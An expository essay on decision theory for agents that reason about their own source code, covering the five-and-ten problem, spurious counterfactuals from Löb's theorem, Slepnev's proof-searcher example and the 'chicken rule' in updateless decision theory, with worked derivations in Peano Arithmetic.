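# The chicken rule and the utility of actions an agent will not take

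## Background: an agent that reasons about its own program

The chicken rule is an instruction that some theorists write into the programs of idealised decision-making agents. It tells the agent to take an action immediately if it can prove that it will not take that action. The rule comes from a branch of decision theory that studies agents which are part of the world they act on and know their own source code. Such an agent rates each available action by working out the utility (a number that measures how good an outcome is) that would follow from it. This causes trouble because an agent that knows itself well enough may prove that it will not take a certain action, and it can then prove almost anything about that action's results.

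In the standard example, a program whose only goal is money chooses between a 5-dollar bill and a 10-dollar bill. It should take the 10. To decide by comparing the bills, it has to value both, so it must answer the question "what would I get if I took the 5?" A person can answer that easily. The program, however, has access to its own source code, and because it is deterministic, that code settles which bill it takes. If the code leads to the 10, it is logically impossible for the same code to lead to the 5. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems that face agents inside their own environment, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that an agent that knew enough about itself would find one of the two scenarios inconsistent. It is then unclear what the agent is comparing when it weighs one scenario against the other.

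*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses the term "counterpossible" for a hypothetical of this kind, one whose premise is logically impossible. Some counterpossibles seem to make sense. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, which means roughly that some problems whose answers are easy to check cannot be solved quickly. People can still describe how the internet's encryption would fail if P did equal NP, and the description would seem just as apt after someone proved that it does not. Standard logic does not support that intuition, because in it every statement follows from a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no formal method for evaluating counterpossibles that a decision theory could use.

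### The agent and the universe as two programs

The usual model strips the situation down to two programs. The universe program, U(), returns a utility. The agent program, A(), returns an action, and U() calls A() somewhere in the course of its run. For the two bills:

```
U():
    if A() = 5, return 5
    otherwise return 10
```

Neither program takes input or uses randomness, so U() returns the same number on every run. A() has the full source code of both programs. It can obtain its own source without storing a complete copy by quining, a standard programming trick in which a program reconstructs its own text as it runs. Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that anyone can already give a theorem-proving program a copy of its own source code and have it search for proofs about itself.

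For each action a, a proof-based agent looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "A() = a implies U() = u", for some utility u. It then takes the action with the highest u it has found. In the example above, "A() = 5 implies U() = 5" and "A() = 10 implies U() = 10" both have short proofs that use only the code of U(), and an agent that relies on those two sentences takes the 10.

Nesov (2010) argues in *Controlling Constant Programs* that we can speak of choice even though the code fixes the output of U() in advance, because the agent may be unable to work out that output. Sentences about the agent's own decision are a special case among those it has not worked out. The agent usually cannot infer whether "A() = 10" is true, but it can make the sentence true by returning 10, and whatever follows about U() then becomes true too.

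### Newcomb's problem and the search for proofs

Proof search has an advantage when the agent's decision enters the world at places that nobody has marked. If the calls to the agent are clearly marked, there is a more direct way to choose between the two bills: replace the call to A() with the number 5, run U(), do the same with 10 and compare the results. A reader raised this with Vladimir Slepnev, the programmer who first published the scheme, and Slepnev granted that his algorithm adds little for such worlds.

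Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the classic case. A player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one holding 1,000 dollars. A highly reliable predictor has already put 1,000,000 dollars in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. The argument for taking both is that the money is already in place, so the two boxes together always contain 1,000 dollars more than the closed one. *On Functional Decision Theory* applies that argument even to a variant with transparent boxes, while granting that almost everyone who takes one box there ends up with a million dollars and most who take both leave with 1,000.

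Slepnev's version in code treats the predictor as a second run of the agent. Action 1 is to take the closed box alone and action 2 is to take both:

```
U():
    closed = 1,000,000 if A() = 1, otherwise 0     (the prediction)
    if A() = 1, return closed                      (the choice)
    otherwise return closed + 1,000
```

One can prove from this code alone that A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000 and that A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000. An agent that finds both proofs takes one box and gets the million.

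Nesov then changes the example so that the predictor runs a differently written program, B(), which always computes the same output as A(). Substitution now gives the wrong answer, because replacing only the visible call to A() leaves B() unchanged. The content of the closed box then stays fixed, and taking both boxes appears to earn 1,000 dollars more. A proof-based agent that can prove A() = B() derives the same two implications as before and takes one box. As Soares and Fallenstein note, a proof about the outcome already covers every place where the decision matters, so the agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) concedes that where the utility depends only on the action taken, a search over all possible policies would also evaluate the actions correctly. He keeps the form "A() = a implies U() = u" because he wants to understand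 agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

Academic decision theory has two main rivals to this approach. Evidential decision theory rates an action by the utility one should expect on learning that one takes it, which *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) writes as E(U | A = a). The calculation divides by the probability of the action, so it gives no value for an action the agent is certain not to take. Causal decision theory rates an action by the utility one should expect if an outside intervention set the action to a, cutting its links to its normal causes, written E(U(a)). In Newcomb's problem, the player's choice does not cause the prediction, so the theory holds the prediction fixed and recommends taking both boxes. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, reject both theories as definitions of ideal choice. Against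 the causal theory, they use a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The causal theory recommends defection, as though one copy could defect while the other cooperates, so each gets 1 when they could have had 2. Many decision theorists hold that defection is rational even in this case.

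The proof-based model grew out of discussions on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai proposed that an agent should view the world as a program that calls the agent's own code as a subroutine, and should choose the output whose logical consequences it most prefers. This became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT, because the agent does not update its beliefs on its observations before choosing, though this doesn't matter in one-off choices like those above. Dai left the hardest step, working out the logical consequences, to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine". Slepnev used proof search for this step in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), where the agent searches all proofs up to a maximum length. He came to dislike the limit because nothing in the universe program determines it. In *A model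 of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), he gave the agent an oracle instead, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether a given sentence has a proof of any length. Such an agent could not be built, but is meant to define what a best choice would be.

### What "implies" means in these proofs

The word "implies" in "A() = a implies U() = u" stands for the material conditional of formal logic, written with an arrow. "P → Q" is false in one case only, when P is true and Q is false. In every other case it is true, whether or not P has anything to do with Q. For an agent that in fact takes the 10, the sentences come out like this:

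| Sentence | "If" part | "Then" part | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A() = 10 → U() = 10 | true | true | true |
| A() = 10 → U() = 5 | true | false | false |
| A() = 5 → U() = 5 | false | false | true |
| A() = 5 → U() = 0 | false | false | true |
| A() = 5 → U() = 1,000,000 | false | false | true |

Logicians call the last three sentences vacuously true. Only one of them matches what people mean by "if I took the 5, I would get 5 dollars", but its truth value doesn't distinguish it from the other two. In Slepnev's example, if a deterministic agent does one thing, then it is true that doing anything else would have caused Santa to appear. He adds that when the universe program is computable, any reasonable proof system can also prove such sentences.

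A commenter on the 2010 post showed that an agent can choose badly even when it relies on true conditionals. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, and the agent is given two sentences, "A() = 1 → U() = 1" and "A() = 2 → U() = 5". It compares 1 with 5 and takes action 2, getting 995 less than it could have. Both sentences are then true, the first vacuously because the agent does not take action 1, and the second because action 2 does yield 5. Slepnev replied that the difference between truth and provability seemed to be the heart of decision theory. A proof-based agent acts only on what it can prove, so how well it does depends on which vacuous conditionals are provable and whether it finds their proofs before it decides.

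### What Peano Arithmetic can prove about itself

Most of this work uses Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, as its proof system. PA can deal with programs because any text can be encoded as a number, and the steps of a computation then become relations between numbers. "A() = 10" is therefore a sentence of arithmetic. Proofs are texts too, so for any sentence P there is an arithmetical sentence meaning that some number encodes a PA proof of P. It is written □P and read "P is provable". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes □P from the statement that PA proves P. That statement is a claim about PA made from outside it, whereas □P is a sentence that can appear in PA's own proofs.

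Three facts connect the two levels, and the lecture notes *The Unprovability of Consistency* derive the main theorems from them:

- If PA proves P, then PA also proves □P.
- PA proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q.
- PA proves that if □P, then □□P.

A proof system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if it proves only true sentences. For PA, this means sentences that are true of the ordinary natural numbers. A sound system is consistent, since no contradiction is true, but a consistent system can prove falsehoods as long as they don't lead to a contradiction. Slepnev first wrote "inconsistent" where his argument for the chicken rule supported only "unsound", and changed the word after a reader objected.

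If PA is sound, then "□P → P" is true for every sentence P, but Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves □P → P only when it proves P itself. Graham Priest, in a review essay for Inference (2021), compares Löb's proof to an old paradox about the sentence C, "if C is true, then Julius Caesar was a frog". Suppose C is true. Then what it states holds, and since C is true, Caesar was a frog. This shows that if C is true, Caesar was a frog, which is exactly what C states. So C is true, and therefore Caesar was a frog.

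Löb's proof replaces "true" in the paradox with "provable", and the result is a theorem. Suppose PA proves "□P → P". By a construction due to Kurt Gödel, there is a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "□S → P". Now suppose, reasoning inside PA, that S is provable. Then "□S → P" is provable because it is equivalent to S, and □S is provable by the third fact above. So P is provable, and by the assumption P follows. PA has therefore proved "□S → P". Since this is equivalent to S, PA also proves S, and by the first fact it proves □S. From □S and "□S → P", PA proves P.

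The theorem affects how programs that reason about proofs behave. Levine describes FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma by cooperating if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on a proof of the other's. Let P be "both cooperate". If P has a proof, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so both cooperate. PA can verify this from their code, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, and both cooperate. The same mechanism can lead an agent to take the 5-dollar bill.

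Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction, such as "0 is not equal to 0". The sentence "PA is consistent" is "not □⊥", which is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If PA proved this sentence, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

It follows that one can add □⊥, in effect the sentence "PA is inconsistent", to PA as a new axiom without creating a contradiction. If it did create one, PA could refute □⊥ and so prove its own consistency. Provided that PA is consistent, the enlarged theory is the standard example of a system that is consistent but not sound, and *The Unprovability of Consistency* sets it as an exercise. By another theorem of Gödel's, any consistent set of axioms of this type has a model, a structure in which all the axioms hold. A model of the enlarged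 theory contains an object that satisfies the formula for "encodes a proof of a contradiction". This object cannot be 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary number, because PA can prove for each of those that it encodes no such proof. It must lie beyond all of them, among extra elements that obey PA's axioms but are not ordinary natural numbers. Logicians call a model with such elements non-standard.

PA proves exactly the sentences that hold in all its models, including these strange ones. An agent that relies on PA therefore cannot rule out that it is in a non-standard model where □⊥ holds. Every sentence counts as provable in such a model, including the sentence that the agent will not take the action it is about to take.

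## Spurious counterfactuals and the five-and-ten problem

Decision theorists call the choice between the two bills the five-and-ten problem. The two short proofs that solve it exist, but PA may contain others, and an agent that finds a proof of "A() = 10 → U() = 0" before it finds the proof that the 10 yields 10 will take the 5. Because of Löb's theorem, such a proof can exist even if the agent has no other reason to take the 5.

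### The derivation line by line

Take an agent that records, for each action, the first utility for which it finds a proof, and then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. Benson-Tilsen sets out in nine lines how it can end up with the 5. Each line is something that PA proves, as long as the two lines marked with an asterisk hold:

```
1.      A() = 5 → U() = 5
2.      □(A() = 5 → U() = 5)
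3. (*)  the agent finds the proof of "A() = 5 → U() = 5"
4.      □(A() = 5) → □(A() = 5)
5.      □(A() = 5) → □(A() ≠ 10)
6.      □(A() = 5) → □(A() = 10 → U() = 0)
7. (*)  □(A() = 5) → the agent finds the proof of "A() = 10 → U() = 0"
8.      □(A() = 5) → A() = 5
9.      A() = 5
```

Line 1 comes from the code of U(). Line 2 follows because whatever PA proves, it also proves to be provable. In line 3 the agent finds this proof and records 5 as the value of taking the 5. Line 4 introduces the supposition that "A() = 5" has a proof, which the next lines use. A program that returns 5 does not return 10, so under this supposition "A() ≠ 10" has a proof too (line 5). If PA refutes "A() = 10", it can prove any conditional with that antecedent, including "A() = 10 → U() = 0" (line 6). If the agent finds that proof and records 0 for the 10 (line 7), it compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5 (line 8).

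Line 8 has the form □P → P, where P is "A() = 5". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P itself, which is line 9, and if PA is sound, the agent takes the 5. Any utility below 5 would have the same effect as 0. The agent makes no logical error and follows its instructions exactly.

The two marked lines need an extra assumption. Benson-Tilsen's agent has a provability oracle, as in Slepnev's 2011 model, so no proof is too long for it to find, but the order of its questions still matters. If "A() = 5" is provable, then PA proves every conditional about the 10, including that it yields 0 and that it yields a million. The agent records only the first one it comes to. Line 7 therefore holds only if PA can prove that the agent asks about 0 before any other value for the 10. Line 3 needs a similar proof about the 5. If the agent's code makes it plain that it asks about a utility of 5 first when it considers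 the 5, and about a utility of 0 first when it considers the 10, then both lines hold and the agent takes the 5.

If lines 3 and 7 held for every agent, the same argument would also prove that the agent takes the 10. PA proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10". Suppose "A() = 10" is provable. Then "A() ≠ 5" is provable, and so is "A() = 5 → U() = 0". The agent finds that proof, compares 10 with 0 and takes the 10. So if "A() = 10" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves it. PA would then prove both that the agent takes the 5 and that it takes the 10. Since PA is consistent, at least one of the two arguments must fail for any given agent.

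With the search order described above, the argument for the 10 fails. It would require PA to prove that the agent finds "A() = 10 → U() = 10", and hence that the oracle answered no to the earlier question about 0. But PA cannot prove of any sentence that it has no proof in PA. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so a proof that one sentence is unprovable would let PA prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

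A reader of *What a reduction of "could" could look like* had run into the same obstacle in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that proves "if I cooperate, I get 5" and "if I defect, I get 2" will cooperate, but it cannot prove that it will. It cannot rule out that its axioms are inconsistent and that it will also find a proof of "if I defect, I get 42". This ignorance protects the agent. Benson-Tilsen concludes that it is dangerous for a proof-searching agent to know the order in which it would find proofs, and he works out which action each order leads to.

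### A version that does not depend on the order

Demski and Garrabrant use an agent for which the order of the search makes no difference, because it can act on only one kind of proof:

```
A():
    spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
        "A() = 5 → U() = x, and A() = 10 → U() = y"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if a proof turns up with x greater than y, return 5
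    otherwise return 10
```

The agent's payoff is the number it returns. One would expect the search to fail, since the 5 is worth less than the 10, and the agent to return 10 by default.

Let P be the sentence "A() = 5 → U() = 5, and A() = 10 → U() = 0". If P has a proof, the agent finds it and returns 5. The first half of P is then true because the universe returns 5, and the second half is true because the agent does not return 10. PA can check this from the two programs, so it proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. An agent that searches long enough therefore always finds the proof and takes the 5. Demski and Garrabrant admit they "slightly cheated" in this example. It favours the 5 only because the programmer made the 5 the response to a proof and the 10 the default.

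*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a LessWrong post, gives a simpler example. An agent can drink coffee, for a utility of 1, or kill itself, for a utility of −100. Its rule is to kill itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise to drink the coffee. A proof that it will kill itself would make it do so, and therefore, by Löb's theorem, it does. Nobody would write such a rule on purpose, because a proof that one will do something is no reason to do it. The post argues that the agent in the five-and-ten problem implicitly follows the same rule. Its code only compares utilities, but it takes the 5 if it can prove that it will.

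### Vacuous truths, spurious counterfactuals and false beliefs

Demski and Garrabrant call a proof like that of P a spurious proof. They use the term "spurious counterfactuals" for the more general problem, which also affects agents that do not reason by proof. A spurious counterfactual is a statement of the form "if I took action a, the utility would be u" that an agent accepts only because it does not take a.

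A vacuously true conditional does no harm unless the agent proves it, because the agent acts only on sentences that it proves. Even a proven one may be harmless if it makes the worse action look bad. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a person who knows that they will take the 10 and tries to work out what would be true if they took the 5. The person may come up with something absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind!", but they still see that taking the 5 would turn out badly, and they take the 10. The formal agent can instead take the 5, know that it does, and fail to see its mistake because its prediction about the 10 is absurd.

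An agent might also take the 5 because of an ordinary false belief, such as that the 10-dollar bill is a forgery. It would lose the same 5 dollars, but it could discover its mistake by examining the bill or trying to spend it. The agent in the derivation is not wrong about the bill. Given that it takes the 5, "A() = 10 → U() = 0" is a true sentence of arithmetic, so no observation can refute it, and with more thought the agent would only check a valid proof again. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the error is stable in this way. Outside the proof-based setting, a spurious counterfactual may be false, but it can still last because an agent that avoids an action never gets the feedback that would correct its view of that action.

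They do not expect future machines to have quite this problem with their own predictability. The example interests them because it is unclear how the agent should work out what an action would lead to, even though everything about the world is known and the agent only has to pick the larger sum of money.

### Slepnev's malicious proof searcher

Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. Nesov and another LessWrong user, orthonormal, then asked for a formal example. Slepnev, who posts there as cousin_it, supplied one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), two years before Benson-Tilsen's paper. His agent checks a proof it receives from elsewhere instead of searching for one itself. If the proof is valid and shows that a certain action is best, the agent takes that action; otherwise it decides by some other means.

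The obvious way to write this down fails. The proof would have to include statements about what the agent does when it receives that very proof, so it would have to contain its own text, and no proof is long enough for that. Slepnev therefore adds a third program, Q(), which produces the proof. The proof can then refer to itself as "the output of Q()" without quoting itself:

```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1, return 5
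    otherwise return 10

A(P):
    if P is a valid proof that, for some a and u,
        A(Q()) = a → U() = u, and A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u
        then return a
    otherwise decide by other means
```

Unlike the earlier agents, this one requires a proof that every alternative to a yields at most u, but it can still choose the worse action. Let X be the sentence "A(Q()) = 1 → U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5", and let Q() be a program that searches all possible proofs and returns the first proof of X it finds. If X is provable, Q() finds a proof, the agent accepts it and returns 1, and U() returns 5. Both halves of X are then true, the second because the agent returned 1. The proof system can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if X is provable, then X", and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q() therefore returns a proof of X, and the agent takes action 1 for a utility of 5, although action 2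 would have yielded 10.

In a comment on Slepnev's post, Nesov attributed the problem to two features of the set-up. Q() rejects natural proofs, which come from the code of the universe, and accepts only a spurious one; and the agent acts on whatever proof Q() returns. An ordinary proof searcher differs from Q() only in accepting any proof. Nesov added, half in jest, that this was a new level of danger from "oracle AI", meaning an AI that only answers questions, since an agent that takes its answers seriously can be argued into anything. Slepnev concluded that a UDT agent cannot safely rely on just any module that guarantees valid mathematical arguments, because valid arguments can lead it to arbitrary actions.

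Slepnev argued that a searcher might accidentally behave like Q(), a program designed to prefer bad advice, even if nobody would build Q() on purpose. His reason concerns the lengths of proofs.

### Limits on proof length

A real agent has to stop searching at some length of proof, and it will probably try short proofs before long ones. With the two bills, this is enough to avoid the problem, because the natural proofs only read off what U() returns and are shorter than a spurious proof, which has to go through Löb's theorem. Demski and Garrabrant grant that an agent which searches through short proofs first, and acts on any comparison it finds, will take the 10. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* agrees in a reply to a reader, but expects spurious proofs to come first more often as the universe grows more complicated.

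Suppose that U() has to carry out a long and complicated computation before it returns 10. Any natural proof that the 10 is the better choice must follow that computation, which makes the proof longer. The spurious proof stays about the same length because it doesn't need to establish what that part of the program returns. If the agent's limit on proof length falls between the two, the agent will find the spurious proof but not the natural one. Slepnev made this change to his own example, and Demski and Garrabrant describe the general case, in which one replaces the universe with another that provably behaves the same but is harder to predict. A designer could also cause the error by having the agent first consider actions that are likely to have short proofs, which seems a harmless way to save time. Slepnev also notes that if the long computation ends in 0 instead of 10, the agent may take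 the right action because of the spurious proof, so a good result is no evidence that it reasoned well.

Raising the limit does not solve the problem, since Demski and Garrabrant's agent takes the 5 precisely when it searches for long enough. Removing the limit does not help either. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev warns that an agent without a limit may find a "silly" counterfactual first and stop before it reaches the "serious" one. By acting on the silly counterfactual, the agent can make the counterfactual's "if" part false and so make the whole sentence true. Slepnev thought the bigger problem was that nobody could say exactly what distinguishes silly counterfactuals from serious ones. Readers suggested judging by proof length, but he replied that altering the proof system to make some proofs longer than others could defeat this test.

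It is less certain that an agent that takes the shortest proof first would fall into the trap. In the comments on the 2012 post, orthonormal asked whether one could write a universe program that guarantees such an agent finds a particular spurious proof first. Slepnev did not know. Another reader, gRR, proposed a series of programs. Slepnev objected that Löb's theorem does not easily apply to one of them, because the agent might find a different proof earlier. Benson-Tilsen later marked this gap with asterisks. gRR abandoned another version after noticing that its universe would treat every agent the same way, regardless of the agent's code. The discussion ended without an example that both of them accepted. The argument from length gives good reason to distrust short proofs, but it does not show that an agent that prefers them must go wrong.

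Slepnev's 2010 agent also had a limit, but a different part of its design made it safe. It collected every proof it could find up to the limit, then took the action with the highest utility it had proved. Suppose such an agent could prove "A() ≠ 10" well within the limit. A few more steps would give it a proof that taking the 10 yields a million. It would then take the 10, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, the agent has no such proof. The danger arises for agents that accept the first value they find, or that take advice from a searcher that has already made its selection.

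### Uncertainty about the situation

People often reply to the five-and-ten problem that no real agent has complete knowledge. An AI might know its source code perfectly and still be unsure about the hardware it runs on or the situation it is in. If the agent is never certain what it will do, it seems unable to prove that it will not take the 10.

Demski and Garrabrant answer that the proof often still works. An agent that is 95% certain that it faces a five-and-ten problem can have the usual trouble within that 95%. The agent is uncertain about the world, but the derivation depends on the agent's own code, which it still knows. Suppose it has a spurious proof that, in the five-and-ten problem, taking the 5 yields 5 dollars and taking the 10 yields 0. This part of the calculation favours the 5 by 0.95 × 5, or 4.75 dollars. The agent will then take the 5, as the spurious proof requires, unless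 the remaining 5% of cases favour the 10 by more than 95 dollars on average.

If an agent thinks a hardware fault might make it act differently, it gives every action a probability above zero and can calculate what to expect from each one without dividing by zero. But those expectations may still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is confident it will take the left path. A cosmic ray could damage its circuits and send it right, but it would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. When the agent asks what would happen if it went right, it imagines itself damaged, so it goes left. The right path may be better, but the agent never considers taking it in good working order. If it goes left only for this reason, its reasoning is faulty.

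In a comment on Slepnev's 2012 post, a reader proposed giving the agent a tiny chance of changing its mind at random, which was meant to prevent the spurious proofs. Slepnev replied that this causes problems when the world contains more than one copy of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, one copy serves as the prediction and another makes the choice. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance that a coin flip will replace its decision, and that the agent otherwise takes both boxes. If the choosing copy takes only the closed box, a coin flip must have caused it, and that coin flip had no influence on the prediction. The closed box therefore has only a 0.5% chance of being full, whichever action the agent takes. The agent expects $5,000 from taking one box and $6,000 from taking both, so it takes both, as causal decision theory recommends.

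The calculation gives a different result if the two copies share a single source of randomness, because the coin flip that changes the choice then also changes the prediction, so an agent that takes one box finds it full. But someone has to write that shared source into the problem, which amounts to telling the agent where its copies are, and proof-based agents were meant to discover that themselves.

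## The chicken rule and the proof that it works

Random noise keeps every action possible, but it weakens the link between an agent and its copies. The chicken rule keeps every action possible without noise, because it makes the agent do the opposite of what any proof about its choice would predict. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* builds the rule into an agent with three steps:

```
A():
    1. for each action a: if PA proves "A() ≠ a", return a
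    2. for each action a: find a u such that PA proves "A() = a → U() = u"
    3. return the action with the highest u
```

The agent uses a provability oracle to answer its questions about proofs. Step 1 is the chicken rule. If there is a proof that the agent won't take some action, the agent takes it. Slepnev called this playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If step 2 finds no utility for some action, the agent gives up without choosing.

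The idea behind the rule goes back to a remark in *Controlling Constant Programs*. Nesov considers an agent that proves two different utilities for the same action, such as 1,000 and 2,000 for taking both boxes. The agent could then prove that taking both boxes leads to a contradiction, and so that it won't take them. Nesov wrote that this normally can't happen. When a reader asked why not, the reply was that the chicken rule would prevent it.

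Nesov described the rule's origin in a comment on Slepnev's 2011 post. Members of a decision theory mailing list had been looking for conditions under which an agent would find the intended proofs, and in April 2011 Nesov stated one explicitly: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". He was not sure that anyone had published a proof using it. Later that year Slepnev posted a thought experiment involving an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that the rule gave a much nicer result there. Slepnev confirmed this account.

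### The two lemmas for Newcomb's problem

In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, action 1 is taking only the closed box and action 2 is taking both. He uses two lemmas to prove that the agent chooses action 1.

**Lemma 1.** PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000".

If A() = 1, every call to A() returns 1, so the closed box holds 1,000,000 and U() returns that amount. If A() = 2, the closed box is empty and U() returns 0 + 1,000. Neither derivation depends on how A() reaches its decision.

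**Lemma 2.** If PA is sound, it proves no other utility for either action.

Suppose PA also proved "A() = 1 → U() = 42". By Lemma 1, A() = 1 would then imply that U() returns both 42 and 1,000,000. No program returns two different numbers, so PA would prove "A() ≠ 1". The agent would learn of this proof in step 1 and return 1, which would make "A() ≠ 1" false. A sound system proves no falsehoods, so PA has no proof of "A() = 1 → U() = 42". The same argument works for any other wrong number and for action 2. The order in which the agent checks the actions doesn't matter, because any action it returns in step 1 is one that PA has proved it does not take.

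Step 1 therefore finds nothing. Step 2 finds a value of 1,000,000 for taking only the closed box and 1,000 for taking both boxes, with no competing values. Step 3 then returns 1, so the agent gets the million.

A reader pointed out that a program that always returns 1 would do just as well, without any proofs. Slepnev answered that the same A() works for many universe programs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of the agent, U() calls A() for both players. PA proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. The argument of Lemma 2 rules out other values, so the agent cooperates.

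### What a step that never runs can change

A sound agent never acts on the chicken rule, because it would first need a proof that it does not take some action, and taking that action would make the proof's conclusion false. Some readers of Slepnev's posts therefore wondered what the rule was for. It matters because the agent's proofs in PA are about its code, and the rule is part of that code. Soundness alone does not keep an agent from finding spurious proofs, although one reader argued that it does. Spurious conditionals are true, and the agent in the previous section that took the 5-dollar bill used a sound system throughout.

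The five-and-ten problem shows the difference. Suppose the agent checks the 10-dollar bill first in step 1. PA then proves:

```
□(A() = 5)  → □(A() ≠ 10)
□(A() ≠ 10) → A() = 10
```

Under the chicken rule, a proof that the agent takes the 5 would cause it to take the 10. Benson-Tilsen's derivation used Löb's theorem, which requires PA to prove □P → P. When P is "A() = 5", PA instead proves that if P is provable, then P is false, so the derivation can no longer conclude that the agent takes the 5.

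Another reader suggested dropping step 1 and letting the agent choose the best action among those that PA does not rule out. This keeps the agent from taking an action that PA has refuted, but it defeats the rule's purpose. If PA proved that the agent takes a certain action, that action would be the only one left, and the agent would take it whatever its utility. A reply called this fatalist because the agent would be predicting its action from the laws of nature when it should be asking what to do.

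Benson-Tilsen objects that an agent with the chicken rule seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. The agent does lose some self-knowledge, but less than the objection might suggest. If PA is sound, it cannot prove "A() ≠ a" for any available action. If there are at least two actions, it cannot prove "A() = a" either, since that would rule out the others. But PA can still prove what follows from each action and that two programs return the same output, which is all the agent needs in Newcomb's problem.

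The loss matters when other programs try to predict the agent. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. If FairBot and an agent with the chicken rule both use PA, FairBot finds no such proof. If PA proved that the agent cooperates, it would also prove that the agent does not defect, and the chicken rule would make the agent defect. So FairBot defects against the agent, even though two FairBots cooperate with each other.

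Benson-Tilsen also asks whether the agent would delete the rule if it could edit its own source code, and he leaves the question open. The agent might have reason to delete it because PA cannot prove that step 1 never fires, which would amount to proving PA's own consistency. As far as the agent can prove, the rule might one day make it take a disastrous action without looking at the action's utility. But without the rule, an agent in the five-and-ten problem may take the 5, depending on the order of its search. PA also cannot prove which bill a successor that keeps the rule would take in that problem, so the agent has no proof of how much keeping the rule is worth.

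### Why consistency is not enough

The proof of Lemma 2 ends with PA proving a falsehood. This contradicts PA's soundness, but it contradicts PA's consistency only if PA also proves that the agent takes the action in question. Commenters on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* worked out when PA proves this.

Suppose the agent checks action 1 first and PA proves "A() ≠ 1". PA can also prove that this proof exists and that the agent's code responds to it by returning 1. PA therefore proves "A() = 1" as well, which is a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, the first action the agent checks, whichever it is, does not trigger the rule.

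The argument fails for action 2. The agent checks action 2 only if PA has no proof of "A() ≠ 1", and PA cannot prove that any sentence lacks a PA proof. PA therefore can't prove that the agent checks action 2, so it may prove the false statement "A() ≠ 2" and still be consistent.

PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", which is consistent but not sound, provides an example. Call this theory T. An agent that uses T in Newcomb's problem, and checks action 1 first, goes wrong as follows:

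- T proves that T itself is inconsistent, and therefore that every sentence has a proof in T, including "A() ≠ 1".
- From the agent's code, T concludes that the agent returns 1 at the first check, and so that it does not return 2.
- In fact T has no proof of "A() ≠ 1", because T is consistent and proves "A() = 1". The agent moves on to the check on action 2, finds the proof of "A() ≠ 2" and takes both boxes.

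The agent leaves with 1,000 dollars without comparing any utilities. If it had checked action 2 first, it would have taken only the closed box and won the million, for an equally bad reason.

The commenters also found that the argument doesn't need full soundness. With two actions, the rule never fires as long as adding "PA is consistent" to PA's axioms doesn't produce a contradiction. Anyone who believes that PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers will accept this too, so for PA the weaker assumption makes little practical difference. The example of T shows that an agent with bad axioms can still fail even if those axioms are consistent.

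### What the oracle is for

If an ordinary program halts, PA can prove what it returns by writing out its finitely many steps. So if A() were such a program and returned 1, PA would have a proof of "A() ≠ 2", though possibly an enormously long one. A chicken rule that covered proofs of every length would then make A() return 2, contradicting the assumption that it returned 1. An ordinary program therefore can't apply the rule to all proofs and still return an action.

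The oracle removes this difficulty. PA can confirm a yes from the oracle by checking the proof in question, but it cannot confirm a no. In Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses only after the oracle has answered no to both questions in step 1, so PA cannot derive the choice. The universe is still deterministic, but PA cannot use that fact to prove that the agent won't take a given action.

One reader doubted that a halting oracle could help an agent that itself calls the oracle. A halting oracle reports whether ordinary programs halt, but it cannot answer every question about programs that consult it. Slepnev replied that A() uses the oracle to check whether a program that searches all PA proofs for a certain sentence would halt, not whether A() itself halts. The search program is ordinary because it never calls the oracle, and A() appears only in the sentence it looks for. In Slepnev's view,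 the proof seems to work even if PA's only assumption about the oracle is that it always gives the same answer to the same question.

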